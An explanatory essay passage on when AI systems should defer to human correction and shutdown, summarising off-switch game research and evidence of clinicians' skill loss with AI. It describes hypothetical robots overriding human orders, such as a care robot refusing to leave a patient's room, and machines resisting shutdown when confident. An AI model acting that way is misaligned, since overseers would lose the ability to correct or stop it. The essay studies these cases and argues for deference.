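The same problem arises for a machine that has to decide whether to let a person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot whose goal is to serve a human's interests, but which is uncertain what those interests are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

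Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the human, and switching off is worth 0:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acts at once | Asks a human who is always right | Asks a human who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

If the human is always right, the robot never does worse by asking her first, because she stops it only when stopping it is better for her. If she makes mistakes, asking helps in this example only when her error rate is lower than the robot's chance of being wrong. A robot with a 5% chance of being wrong therefore does better by acting without asking a human who is wrong 10% of the time.

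Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general result for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The robot's gain from leaving the decision to the human is:

*σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)*

Here, *E[π′]* is the average rate at which the human's willingness to let the robot act rises with the action's value, and *Pr(C)* is the probability that she reverses the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well she responds to what is at stake. The second is the loss her reversals would cause if they were random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't defer to the toddler, because the car has a clear task and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to switch it off.

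They assume that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, however, people were slightly less likely to correct the worst recommendations than the others. If real overseers behave like that, a robot has less reason to defer to them than the model suggests. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a message from the human to the robot and finds that the human has no incentive to lie, so in that version the robot only has to allow for human mistakes.

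Designers could make a robot more willing to accept shutdown by making it less certain of what people want, but a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to be useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the need to balance this inefficiency against the risk of too much certainty, which gives the robot less reason to let an irrational human switch it off.

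Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes orders the wrong thing. A robot that always obeys can't do better than she does. They prove that if a robot has a correct model, estimates her preferences from her orders and acts on that estimate, it does at least as well on average as an obedient robot, and better whenever she isn't perfectly rational. In the long run, it follows an order only when that order is best for her.

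The proof depends on the robot having the right idea of what a person might care about. If a care robot's model included a patient's comfort and safety but not privacy, an order to leave the room would look like a mistake, and the robot would stay. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out things that mattered obeyed too rarely, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

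Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys the first ten orders while calculating whether its model would have led it to follow each one if it had been the first order received. A robot with a good model should nearly always follow a first order, so frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. The safeguard improved results when the model was incomplete and didn't worsen them when it was complete. The researchers recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

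Obedience can therefore be worthwhile even if the person is usually less accurate than the machine, because it accepts small, regular losses to reduce the risk of a rare, large one. Suppose needless stops lose 2 units of value a year, and each year there is a 1% chance that the machine's model of human aims is badly wrong, which would do 500 units of harm. If the overseer would prevent that harm half of the time, obeying her orders to stop saves 2.5 units a year on average, slightly more than the needless stops lose. If she would prevent it only a third of the time, obedience saves about 1.7 units a year, which is less than they lose.

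The robot in the off-switch game would not let a person switch it off if it was sure that its model was right. A machine that accepts shutdown only from someone it judges more accurate than itself will be hardest to stop when it is confidently wrong. People can safely follow a better AI on individual cases only if it lets them stop it even when it judges them less accurate.

### Losing the ability to check

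Even if the AI always accepts shutdown, someone has to notice when to shut it down. The argument that deference conflicts with keeping a human check is most convincing here, because people who have followed an AI for years may no longer be able to recognise its failures or work without it.

The most direct evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. It found that the Polish endoscopists mentioned earlier detected precancerous growths less often without AI after their clinics had introduced it. According to Sánchez, whose review found no other direct evidence of such skill loss, the study covered 1,443 procedures, and allowing for chance, the true fall in the detection rate could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the odds of finding a growth were still 31% lower.

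The fall matters to patients because finding more of these growths reduces the risk of bowel cancer and death. But the researchers didn't assign procedures at random, so differences between patients, seasonal changes or a trend that had already begun could explain some or all of the fall. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* urges caution for this reason, while accepting that AI may change how endoscopists behave. Doctors might also learn from an AI that keeps pointing out growths they would have missed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* describes evidence of either learning or deskilling as scarce.

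It is also unclear whether the endoscopists lost a skill or just paid less attention. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* raises the possibility that their focus or the way they looked at the screen had changed. If they had got used to waiting for the AI to mark a growth, a reminder or a few unaided procedures might restore their performance, but if they had forgotten what subtle growths look like, they would need retraining. An overseer who has to step in during an emergency may not have time for any of these remedies.

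Skill loss can be acceptable if the only aim is good average results. Suppose endoscopists find growths in 32% of procedures with AI, an invented figure, and that their rate without it really does fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. A clinic then finds growths more often than it did before the AI if it uses the AI in more than about 63% of procedures. But a safety check is needed when the AI is unavailable or wrong, which is when the loss of skill does harm.

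The obvious remedy is practice. A hospital could let its radiologist decide some cases alone, but if she is 80% accurate and the AI is 90% accurate, every 100 such cases would produce about ten extra errors. It would be better for her to record her own reading before seeing the AI's, and for the hospital to report the AI's reading unless she has a specific reason to override it. This takes time but doesn't reduce accuracy. At five minutes a scan, reading 100 of every 1,000 scans this way takes a little over eight hours. Old scans with known answers would teach her more, because she could find out immediately what she had missed.

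She also needs to rehearse stopping the system, because reading scans doesn't prepare her for that. The Tupolev's pilots had attended a course on TCAS but had never practised responding to it in a simulator, because the simulators lacked the equipment. A hospital could run a drill in which the AI starts to fail and the staff have to notice, switch it off and carry on without it.

New staff are a harder problem, because a trainee who has always worked with the AI may never have acquired the skill that an experienced radiologist practises to keep. The trainee would need many more unaided cases, which would take up some of the time the hospital bought the AI to save. There is so little evidence on how quickly these skills fade that the hospital can't calculate in advance how much practice is enough. It would have to keep testing its staff without the AI and give them more practice when their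 results fall.
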